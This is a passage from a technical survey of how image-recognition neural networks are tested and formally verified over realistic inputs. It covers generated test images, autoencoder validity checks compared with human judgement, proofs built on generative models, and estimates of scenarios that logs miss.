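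An input can also be realistic without being valid. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that looks for defects in photographs of power lines. The company used software to add Canadian snow to pictures taken in South Korea, and in one picture the snow hid so much that even an expert could not have found a defect. A camera in Canada will sometimes take a picture like that, but it is no use for measuring how well the classifier finds defects. The system still needs some way to detect during use that its view is blocked.

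*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows three images that a digit classifier got wrong. People still see the expected 9 in one, a digit other than the expected one in another, and no digit in the third. Only the image of the 9 is clear evidence of a fault in the classifier, and that fault matters in use only if the system could receive a similar image.

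### Three ways to make a test image

The simplest generators change the pixels of an existing image. DLFuzz adds faint noise, chosen to make an error more likely. DeepXplore makes stronger changes, such as brightening the whole image or covering part of it with random pixels. If the change is small enough, the label will almost certainly stay the same. But Riccio and Tonella consider these images more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because a working camera rarely produces such noise. The generated images also stay close to the originals, so large parts of the valid set go untested.

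Other generators use a *generative model*, which learns from data how to turn a short list of numbers into a new example. The set of possible lists is called the *latent space*, and it is much smaller than the space of images. A small change to the list can alter the slant of a digit or the colour of a car, which would otherwise take thousands of coordinated pixel changes. Sinvad, for example, adds a random amount to one number in the list.

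Maryam and colleagues search the latent space with a genetic algorithm. They score each image x by

score(x) = confidence in the expected label − highest confidence in any other label

A negative score means the classifier gave a different answer. The program makes slightly altered copies of the starting list, keeps those with the lowest scores, combines parts of them, and adds random noise. If the best score stops improving, it doubles the noise. To avoid unrealistic images, it keeps every number within the range seen during the generative model's training. The search ends at the first negative score, so it will often return an image that is only just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, and such images are often ambiguous to people too.

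The images can only be as good as the generative model. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, could not get Sinvad's original model to work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Maryam and colleagues found that simple models were good enough for handwritten digits. On harder datasets, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their label.

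The remaining approach is to edit a model of the scene. DeepJanus does this for digits by converting each one into curves and moving the points that control them. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) does it for roads. Each colour image in the paper is 1,242 by 375 pixels, or about 1.4 million numbers. The paper replaces these with three numbers between 0 and 1, which move a car from left to right, move it from near to far, and lower the contrast of the picture as they increase. A program places the car on a picture of a road and shrinks it towards the vanishing point as the distance grows.

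They generated 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road. They chose the settings with a Halton sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random points and so leaves fewer gaps where a blind spot could go unnoticed. They then ran two car detectors, SqueezeDet and Yolo, on every image. SqueezeDet did well overall but had a blind spot in the middle of the road on the right. Yolo had one on the far left and did worse the further away the car was.

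This approach largely avoids the oracle problem, because the program placed the car and so has its true position. It also produces failures that an engineer can describe in words, such as "cars on the far left". But the tests cover only scenes that the three numbers can describe. The blind spots might move or disappear with another car or road, and Dreossi and colleagues say that a full comparison would need many combinations of cars and roads. Some tasks also have no suitable scene model, and Riccio and Tonella could not find one for ImageNet.

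### Checking validity with an autoencoder

People can judge whether an image is valid, but paying them to look at thousands of images is slow and expensive. The usual automatic substitute is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the image from that list. The reconstruction error measures how badly it does:

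e(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Testers train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits should reconstruct digits well and a picture of a shoe badly. The check accepts an image only if its reconstruction error is below a threshold.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set the threshold with the help of a second dataset that is certain to be invalid. For a classifier of house numbers, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored both datasets, tried many thresholds and kept the one that separated them best. (Their score also takes account of how uncertain the decoder is about each pixel.)

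SelfOracle, a tool first developed for self-driving cars, needs no invalid examples. It fits a Gamma distribution to the errors on the training images. The tester chooses α, the share of ordinary images the check may wrongly reject, and SelfOracle sets the threshold θ so that the probability of an error above it, P(e > θ), equals α. With α = 0.01%, the check should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

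Both methods assume that only images like the training data get good scores. Dola and colleagues knew that this assumption can fail, because generative models sometimes assign higher probabilities to images from another dataset than to their training images. They experimented on handwritten digits and house numbers because models trained on those two datasets do not have this problem. That was reasonable for a first test, but it left open whether the check would work on more varied photographs.

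### How the checks compare with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella compared both checks with human judgement in 2022. They ran four generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations) on handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet. They ran a fifth, DeepJanus, on only the two digit datasets. Each generator made 100 misclassified images from 5s for each digit dataset, and the four run on ImageNet each made 20 from pizzas. Two of 220 crowdsourced assessors looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella set aside the images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity.

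On average, the automatic checks passed 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. People accepted about 88% of the images, averaged in the same way, so a check that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often than the automatic checks did. Riccio and Tonella call the 78% agreement a good match, but their own figures suggest it isn't.

The checks also missed most of the invalid images. People rejected 95 images, of which the check from Dola and colleagues caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of the images they caught were house numbers made by DeepJanus, and both checks rejected nearly all of those house numbers, whether valid or not. Of the other 65 invalid images, the check from Dola and colleagues caught ten and SelfOracle caught none.

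On ImageNet, both checks passed every image. Human assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images and accepted six of those, so its 60% acceptance rate is very rough. ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct almost any texture or edge. Sinvad's invalid images were meaningless patchworks of these textures and edges, so their reconstruction errors were low. The check from Dola and colleagues used celebrity portraits as its invalid dataset, but faces share many textures and edges with ImageNet images, so no threshold separated the two sets well.

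The opposite happened with DeepJanus's house numbers. One check rejected all 100 images, and the other passed only one, which people rejected. But people accepted 46 (61%) of the 76 images they agreed on. DeepJanus redraws each digit in black and white. People could still read the digits, but the autoencoders had learned from colour photographs.

The checks were right in one sense, since a black-and-white drawing is not a realistic photograph of a house number. Reconstruction error measures resemblance to the training images, which is closer to realism than to validity. But the ImageNet patchworks show that it isn't a reliable measure of realism either.

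The checks wrongly rejected some of DeepXplore's handwritten digits and wrongly accepted others. The check from Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 digits that people accepted. The original digits have a completely black background, so even a slightly grey one raises the reconstruction error. The check also passed all 18 digits that people rejected. DeepXplore had turned some digits into almost entirely black or white rectangles, and an autoencoder trained on mostly black images can probably rebuild a black rectangle easily.

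### What this does to a failure count

Neither check detects whether the label has changed, which was the biggest problem for house numbers. Only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5. The table tracks the 500 failures that the five generators reported, with counts calculated from the percentages that Riccio and Tonella published.

| Generator | Reported failures | Assessors disagreed | Invalid | Valid, but no longer a 5 | Still a 5 |
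|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 32 | 16 | 11 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 27 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 26 | 7 | 61 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 25 | 14 | 33 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 24 | 30 | 42 | 4 |
| All | 500 | 134 | 70 | 182 | 114 |

So people confirmed only 114 of the 500 as mistakes by the classifier. Sinvad did worst among the generators that people thought made good house numbers. 90% of its images were valid, but people confirmed only six of its 100 reported failures. Riccio and Tonella think this is probably because Sinvad, unlike Feature Perturbations, does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. The search also contributes, since a generator that keeps altering a 5 until the classifier gives another answer may stop because the picture has become a good 3. House numbers are small and blurred, and often have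 parts of neighbouring digits at the edges, so smaller changes can probably turn one digit into another.

A bad validity check can make the classifier look worse than it is by passing invalid images, or hide real faults by rejecting valid ones. The classifier made real mistakes on about 69 of DeepXplore's 100 handwritten digits, and the check from Dola and colleagues would have kept at most ten of them. The same check rejected all of DeepJanus's house numbers, but this removed only four confirmed mistakes.

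A generator that makes very few invalid images can still produce many false failures, because a classifier is much more likely to fail on the invalid ones. If 1% of the images are invalid and the classifier gets all of those wrong, along with 2% of the valid ones, about a third of the recorded failures will be on invalid images. *DILLEMA* (2025) gives an example from a generator that combines language and diffusion models. People correctly classified 99.7% of its images but accepted only 82.7% of the images that the classifier had got wrong. Testers should therefore measure validity among the failures rather than across all generated images.

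Even a clean count of failing inputs is not a failure rate, because the count depends partly on how long the generator runs. Nobody knows how often the failing inputs would occur in use, which was also true of Warner and colleagues' simulated truck.

### Asking people about the doubtful images

Instead of replacing human judgement, Ghobari and colleagues try to use less of it. Their method works on pairs of images, an original and an altered version:

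1. People label a small share of the pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier learns from these labels. It does not see the images themselves, only 13 measures of how the altered version differs from the original.
3. The program accepts the classifier's verdict on every pair for which its confidence is above a chosen limit.
4. People label a few of the remaining pairs, and the classifier is retrained. The program repeats the last two steps until no pairs remain.

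The power-line company made nine versions of each of 847 photographs, adding rain, fog or snow at light, moderate and heavy levels. Two trained labellers looked for distorted, unnatural or illogical pictures, so they were judging realism as well as validity. They could not tell whether a cracked insulator in the original was still cracked in the altered version, so the company's experts had to check. Only 54% of the 6,493 images on which the labellers had agreed were valid.

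The method reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures count the images people labelled as correct, so in the first case the software was right on about 95% of the rest. When people could label between a quarter and three quarters of the images, accuracy averaged 97% across the power-line images and a set of altered CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 images were harder, and people had to label 82% of them to reach 99%.

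Reconstruction error was almost useless for judging the validity of the power-line images. Its correlation with validity was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, while the best of the 13 measures reached 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues attribute this mainly to reusing an autoencoder design from earlier studies without adapting it to these images. Even if they are right, a company that needs a specialist to redesign its validity check for every dataset might prefer to pay people to look at the images.

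Other single measures have similar problems. *TestifAI* (2026) recommends a threshold on image quality to separate failures under plausible conditions from failures on invalid images. But in one of its examples, two altered versions of the same photograph have the same quality score, even though people can identify the subject in only one.

### Starting from a written requirement

A test generator doesn't have to rely on the label of a starting image if someone has written down what the system should do. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from written if-then requirements. For example, if another vehicle is in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead, then the car must not accelerate. The "if" part describes the images to generate, and the system fails a test if it violates the "then" part.

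Software first labels the training images with the terms that appear in the requirements, such as "in the same lane", either by asking a model questions about each picture or by reading a diagram of the scene. The images that meet a requirement's condition are then used to fine-tune an existing image generator, which produces new ones. Fine-tuning matters because the original generator, given only the text, produced pictures from the wrong camera height and with traffic going the wrong way.

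Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for digits, faces, driving and animals. Across the 19 that did not concern animals, 91.9% of the generated images met the requirement's condition, according to classifiers trained to recognise the terms used in the requirements. The average for driving was lower, at 82.3%. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements.

Mozumder and colleagues report a false-failure rate below 11.5% for every requirement they checked by hand, but this is a share of all tests, not of the failures. One requirement is that the car shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of its tests failed. All 30 of the failures they examined showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the car was right not to accelerate. The false-failure rate for this requirement was therefore 11.3%, even though every failure they sampled was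 false.

The researchers suspected that the generator had not learned to judge distance, so they retrained it without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. Only one of the next 1,000 tests failed, and that image did not meet the condition either. Narrowing the tests fixed the false failures, but the tests no longer covered a car waiting 20 metres ahead at a green light.

Another requirement is that the car shall slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The car often failed to do so in images that showed a red light far down the road. These images were valid, but the requirement was too broad. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might limit it to lights within 25 metres. An engineer would want to check that figure against the car's stopping distance, because a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres every second.

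### Limiting movement in latent space

It is also possible to stop a generator from straying too far in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a method called truncation, which pulls every point in the latent space towards the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

w is the list of numbers for one image, w̄ is the average list, and ψ sets how far the image may differ from the average. Setting ψ to 1 leaves each image unchanged, while setting it to 0.6 moves each image 40% of the way towards the average, which makes it more typical and usually more realistic.

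They mixed images from one class with images from a rival class until the classifier changed its answer, and collected 25 of these borderline images for each setting. Two assessors then judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class, so they rejected images that now showed a different class as well as invalid ones. For handwritten digits, the assessors accepted 44% with no truncation and 80% at ψ = 0.6. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the share rose from 52% to 68%. The improvement for digits is unlikely to be luck, but the one for CIFAR-10 is only four images out of 25 and could be.

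The images also became more alike. A standard measure of how different they look fell by 22% for digits and 10% for CIFAR-10. Stronger truncation, at ψ = 0.5, reduced variety further, and the assessors accepted fewer images than at 0.6. On digits, a version that adjusted ψ for each starting point needed 161 starting points to produce 15 accepted images, compared with 504 for 11 without truncation.

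Truncation carries the same risk as any other way of excluding images. Unusual handwriting is far from the average but still real, and a classifier may well fail on it. A tester who sets ψ to 0.6 will get cleaner failures but may never see the ones on unusual handwriting. Researchers face the same choice when they use a generative model to define the set of images for a mathematical proof.

### Valid images that nobody will meet

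Image generators can now draw almost anything, so it is easy to make images that are valid but very unlikely. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and have a language model add something to it. They discard captions with improbable wording, generate an image from each of the others, and use an object detector to confirm that each image contains a dragonfly. They then repeat the process with the caption whose image a weaker classifier did worst on. After three rounds, one caption describes a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, in front of a blurred pond and surrounded by tiny orbiting planets.

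Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one round and 24% after three. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% on generated images without the additions, so the artificial look of the images does not explain the drop. The results do reveal a weakness, since the classifiers often fail to recognise a dragonfly among planets, which people can still do. But these accuracy figures are a poor guide to performance in use, because the wording filter removes only strange sentences, and a fluent sentence can describe a scene that no camera will ever record.

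The automatic check on labels was also weaker than it needed to be. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the detector agreed with people on 521 of 699 images. It rejected 99 images that contained the object and passed 79 that did not, so at least 13% of the images it passed had the wrong label. The problem may get worse with each round, because a caption that tends to hide the object will make the weaker classifier fail, and the method will then build on that caption.

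## Proving behaviour over realistic images only

A test generator checks one image at a time, while a formal proof can cover infinitely many. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to determine whether every input that meets a given condition produces an output within a given limit. A program called a verifier attempts this and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that meets the condition but whose output is outside the limit) or no answer.

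For images, the input condition is hard to specify because nobody can write "contains a dog" as a formula over pixels. If the set of inputs is too wide, the verifier returns counterexamples that no camera would record. A proof over too narrow a set is still sound, but it covers few of the images the system will receive.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2019) describes an attempt to verify a driving network from Audi. The network reads a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. It served as a backup to a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. When the researchers let every pixel take any value, the verifier always produced counterexamples. Experts rejected them because the images, some of which had no texture at all, were so unlike anything seen in practice.

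### Describing the set inside the network

Cheng and colleagues also had no way to write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixel values. Their remedy avoids pixels. A network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, the neuron values, into another. By the last few layers, the list is fairly short and describes features of the road. The method has five steps:

1. People label the training images by whether the road bends to the right. A small extra network learns to predict that label from the neuron values in a late layer of the driving network.
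2. Software runs all the training images through the driving network and records the neuron values in that layer.
3. It encloses the recorded values in a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The simplest one is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each neuron.
4. A verifier searches the polyhedron for a point where the extra network reports a right bend and the driving network's remaining layers steer left. If there is no such point, the property holds everywhere in the polyhedron.
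5. In use, a monitor checks the neuron values for each new image and raises a warning if they fall outside the polyhedron.

This also makes the problem much smaller, because the verifier never has to analyse the earlier layers.

A plain box was often too large. Suppose two neighbouring neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.2 on any training image. The box still includes the point where one is 0 and the other is 1. The researchers therefore sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons, which would remove 64% of the box in this example.

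The training data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varied weather and different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network would never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it would never suggest driving straight on, and suspected that the network was the cause. Unfortunately, driving straight on is probably the more likely mistake, and it also takes the car off the road.

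For other conditions, step 1 failed. An extra network trained to report traffic in the adjacent lanes did about as well as random guessing, probably because the driving network's earlier layers discard information it doesn't need for its output. The method therefore works only for conditions that the network already represents.

The proof depends on both the polyhedron and the extra network, but the monitor checks only the polyhedron. An unfamiliar image inside the polyhedron is not a problem in itself, because the proof covers every point there. However, if the extra network fails to recognise a right bend through heavy spray, the proof does not apply to that image and the monitor gives no warning. Cheng and colleagues accept that, unless the extra network is perfect, the guarantee is only statistical and depends on how often that network misses a bend.

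### An example with two pixels

Another way to describe the set is by the physical cause of the variation, such as the light. Imagine a camera with two pixels, one pointing at a lane stripe and one at the road. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the stripe reads 0.6 and the road 0.2. The network reports a stripe whenever this score is positive:

score = stripe − road − 0.1

Now let the light change, which adds the same amount b to both pixels. If b can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, the score is

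(0.6 + b) − (0.2 + b) − 0.1 = 0.3

The b cancels out, so the network finds the stripe at every one of infinitely many light levels.

A verifier given only the range of each pixel cannot prove this. The stripe can have any value from 0.5 to 0.9 and the road any value from 0.1 to 0.5, so the lowest possible score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1. The counterexample is a uniformly grey picture, which no value of b can produce. It is a small-scale version of the textureless images that Audi's network failed on.

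In a real network, the terms do not cancel so neatly, so verifiers calculate bounds and split the range when the bounds are too loose. For b between −0.1 and 0.1, the stripe's value is at least 0.5 and the road's is at most 0.3. For b between 0.1 and 0.3, the stripe's value is at least 0.7 and the road's is at most 0.5. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, so these two rough calculations prove the property for the whole range.

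The proof does not cover a shadow that falls only on the stripe. If the shadow lowers the stripe's reading to 0.25, the score is −0.05 and the network misses the stripe. The mathematics is correct, but whoever chose the set of images left out shadows.

### Checking every version of a photograph

A computer can check every possible result of some changes to an image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that takes a photograph and a range of changes, such as rotations of up to two degrees either way. It checks whether a classifier keeps its answer, or a steering network stays close to its original angle, for every version of the photograph in that range.

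The infinitely many rotations between −2 and 2 degrees produce only finitely many distinct images, because an image file stores whole-number brightness levels at whole-number positions. Pixel positions are rounded after a rotation, so the file changes only at angles where some pixel crosses the midpoint between two positions. VeriVis calculates these angles and runs the network on each distinct image, of which there are at most 95,496 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Shifting the brightness by up to 100 levels in either direction produces only 200 new images.

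This is a proof because the tests cover every version in the range. VeriVis doesn't need access to a network's internals, so Pei and colleagues could use it on five commercial image-recognition services as well as ten networks. They tried up to 12 kinds of change on each system and found violations in all 15.

For one classifier, MobileNet, a reported average of 31.7% of images passed across four of the kinds of change that take the least computation, with pass rates from 28.5% to 34.6%. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on the same images was 70.7%. Not all of these failures are worrying, because one of the four changes, reflection, included turning the picture upside down, which a properly mounted camera will not do.

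The brightness levels that caused errors followed no obvious pattern, so testing only the darkest and brightest versions of each image would have missed many errors. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a standard gradient-based search. Retraining one classifier on the images that caused violations reduced the number of violations by up to 60%.

Exhaustive checking takes much longer when changes are combined. For VGG-19, a larger classifier, checking one photograph took about 5 seconds for brightness and 12 minutes for rotation. Checking every brightness with every rotation would require about 19 million images, which would take 31 hours for one photograph at the same speed.

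The count of 95,496 also depends on how the software rotates a picture. VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest position. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, blend neighbouring pixels instead, which is closer to what a tilted camera would record. Brightness then varies smoothly with the angle, and they argue that no list of angles can be complete. (Rounding the result to 256 levels would make the list finite again, but far longer.)

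Their tool, Semantify-NN, builds the change into the network as extra layers. For brightness b and contrast c, the layer computes

new pixel = min(max((1 + c) × old pixel + b, 0), 1)

Networks can compute this with ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The extended network takes b and c as inputs instead of thousands of pixel values, and an existing verifier can calculate bounds on its output.

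The table shows the benefit for hue changes, which shift every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. Mohapatra and colleagues took one network for each dataset and calculated the largest shift they could prove harmless, averaged over test images.

| | CIFAR-10 photographs | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Proved with one range for all pixels | 0.2° | 0.9° |
| Proved with a separate range for each pixel | 1.7° | 5.5° |
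| Proved with the extra layer | 21° | 46° |
| Proved with the extra layer and splitting | 58° | 139° |
| Smallest harmful shift found by search | 87° | 143° |

For the traffic signs, the limit proved is close to the limit found by search, so little remains uncertain. Rotation was harder to prove. When it was split into half-degree intervals, each with 100 parts, the proof covered 31.5 of a possible 33.4 degrees for the signs, but only 10.7 of 30.8 for one CIFAR-10 network. These figures seem to concern one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so the limits for ruling out every wrong label would be lower.

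Proving a system's behaviour over a large range of inputs isn't always useful. A hue shift of 139 degrees turns red into green, which daylight never does, and colour is part of what a traffic sign means. Someone who knows road conditions has to say how much the light can change a sign's colours before anyone can judge whether the proof is good enough.

### Putting an image generator in front of the network

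VeriVis and Semantify-NN both start from a photograph, so they don't settle which photographs need checking, a question Goodfellow and Papernot raised in 2017. Some researchers answer it with a generative model, the same kind of model that makes test images. They connect its output to the input of the network under test and treat the two as one network. The verifier then tries to prove that N(G(z)) stays within its limits for every list of numbers z in some region of the latent space, where G is the generator and N is the network under test.

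Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used this arrangement to define when a classifier is correct in general. It must correctly label at least a share 1 − δ of the images that the generator draws at random. The definition assumes that these images are widely varied and nearly all realistic. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and correctly identified 96. The rest were unrecognisable or misread.

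Fijalkow and Gupta wanted to prove a stronger property that also covers small changes to z, but a full proof was too slow, so they measured correctness by sampling. A small classifier scored 99.8% on the usual test digits, but only 92.8% on digits from a generator that had also learned from rotated, sheared and shifted examples. Two generators trained on separate halves of one collection gave similar results. This suggests that chance differences in training have little effect, but both generators would share any gap in the collection.

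Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, obtained actual proofs for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Their generator's inputs have a physical meaning: the distance d and the car's angle to the marking, θ. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from a driving simulator, so that it could draw the camera's view for any d and θ. The property to prove was

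|N(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 m

They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 cm by 0.6 degrees. The verifier proved the property in 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%), and could not decide the other 126 (32%). This took 208 hours, although the images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

A counterexample here comes with a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see where the network fails without interpreting a picture. The network failed close to the marking at negative angles and about 3 m away at positive ones. The proof covers only the views the generator produces, and Serrano and colleagues describe it as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". They also tried adding a latent number for gaps in the marking. Even with the tolerance relaxed to half a metre and a different network, the verifier proved only 89 of 242 cells.

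*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) used a generator without physical inputs. The classifier recognises clothes, and a typical property required any image labelled a sneaker to score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. Without the generator, the search tools' counterexamples looked like random noise, and the verifiers' were little better. With the generator, most counterexamples looked at least somewhat like clothes. One verifier also produced 25 proofs that it could not produce without the generator.

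To make the proofs possible, Toledo and colleagues had to keep the generator tiny, with two latent numbers and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. It can produce only a small part of the variety in real clothes, so the proofs give little assurance about behaviour on a photograph of an unusual shoe.

Their second example shows how much the results depend on the generator. A drone's steering network was too large for the verifiers, so the researchers only searched for counterexamples. For the same network, they found violations of all ten properties with no generator, six with one generator, and two with another. A developer who happened to choose the last generator would make the drone appear much safer.

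A generator can also learn the difference between normal and altered images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators to add effects such as fog, blur and rotation to a given picture. For small photographs with light fog added by software, they proved that the classifier kept the right label on 84 of 100 images. The number fell to 64 when they doubled the permitted variation and to 11 when they increased it fivefold.

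Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but point out that a failed proof produces an image, which people can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when a proof fails. If the generator has never learned to produce images of thick fog, the proof will succeed and there will be no image to inspect.

### What the generator leaves out

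A proof guarantees a failure rate of zero inside the validated set, which testing on a sample cannot do. But it does not reduce the probability that an input falls outside that set, so the overall failure rate can still be as high as that probability.

Strictly, this probability is close to one for a generator. A generator with two latent numbers can produce only a two-dimensional surface of images inside a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a real photograph will almost never match one of them at every pixel. Developers therefore rely on a weaker claim, that each real photograph is close to a generated image and that the network responds to both in the same way. That claim needs separate evidence. By contrast, the polyhedron around Audi's neuron values has volume, so new images can fall inside it and a developer can count how many do.

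The verifier may not cover every image the generator can produce. In most generators, each latent number follows a bell curve, which has no limits, but verifiers need a finite range. Toledo and colleagues allowed three standard deviations either side of the average. With two latent numbers, that leaves out about 0.5% of the generator's images. With 512, the number in their drone generators, it would leave out 75%, because an image is excluded if any one of its numbers is out of range. Five standard deviations would reduce this to 0.03%, but the verifier would have a much larger region to cover.

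Giving the generator more latent numbers lets it produce more kinds of image but makes the proof harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes this as a mismatch of goals, because latent numbers are meant to make generated images diverse, whereas verification needs small sets of images that correspond to definite physical conditions.

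### How far the method has scaled

The 2026 verification competition includes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, joined to a generator that produces its camera images. According to Ladner and colleagues, the combined network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two latent numbers for changes in the surroundings. Transformers, the design behind most current large models, remain difficult to verify. The competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test photographs correctly.

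Ladner and colleagues also describe a rounding problem that affects every proof of this kind. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at each step. An input very close to the limit can therefore count as safe or unsafe depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers fixed the software versions to make their results repeatable, but a car may run the same network on different hardware.

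The most ambitious recent proofs cover a whole manoeuvre. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies automatic emergency braking. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and a second sets the brakes, 20 times a second for up to 12 seconds. Each action changes what the camera sees next, so the proof has to cover 238 successive steps and hold for every image the generator can produce at each step.

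Errors build up over so many steps because each calculation starts from the previous one's approximate result. Akinwande and colleagues therefore combine several methods. They first simulate many runs to find crashes. They then calculate forwards which distances and speeds the car could reach, and split the range where the result is too imprecise. For the hardest cases, they also work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it, then show that the car cannot be in any of those states partway through the run.

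They divided starting distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Cai and colleagues.

| Images | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
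| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new method settled every greyscale cell, and nearly all of the undecided colour cells are ones it had not yet analysed. It found crashes in 35% of cells, but most were unavoidable. At the strongest braking in the model, 7.93 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. Even with that braking, roughly 32% of the starting states are too fast and too close for any controller to avoid a crash.

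The colour result used a simpler distance estimator than the original benchmark's, which is based on attention, the main operation in transformers. In 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells with the simpler estimator but only 10 with the attention-based one. However, the attention-based estimator had an average error of 17 cm, compared with 38 cm for the simpler one. A developer might therefore have to choose between an estimator that is more accurate and one that is easier to verify.

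Proving a weaker guarantee also saves computation. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) checks a random sample of starting states, but for each one it covers every latent value of the generator, and so every image the generator can produce for that state. The guarantee is therefore statistical only over the starting states.

For the colour benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the usual generator with a much smaller one whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. This makes it easier to say what the proof covers. The proof is also stricter than reality in one way, because it lets the conditions change at every step, 20 times a second, while real daylight changes more slowly.

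The generator's pictures also have to resemble what the camera sees. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new colour generator scored 0.82 on simulator images it had not been trained on, while the greyscale generator scored only 0.45. The complete greyscale proof therefore covers rather poor pictures. Even the colour generator's typical error was at least 15 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, whereas the competition's image transformers are tested with changes of a single step. Existing proofs of that kind cover changes far smaller than the difference between a generated image and a real one.

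Akinwande and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it only on simulated images, and suggest using real camera data next. That data would show how much the generator differs from a camera on an actual road, but only in the conditions in which someone had recorded a drive.

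## Measuring what was left out, before and after release

Developers can use a log of recorded situations to estimate roughly how much is missing from it. They can then estimate part of the excluded probability from data instead of relying entirely on an expert's guess. After release, they can add runtime monitors, which check whether the system is still inside its validated set.

Developers need something like this estimate to follow ISO 21448. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that they must show that an unknown scenario is sufficiently unlikely to cause hazardous behaviour, but the standard gives no figure for how unlikely is sufficient and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), evidence on unknown scenarios has to come from statistical testing.

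### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose experts have divided traffic into kinds of situation, and a developer has logged n situations. The obvious way to estimate how common a kind is would be to take its share of the log, but this gives a probability of zero to every kind that the log doesn't contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a better method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. In its simplest form,

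P(the next situation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log.

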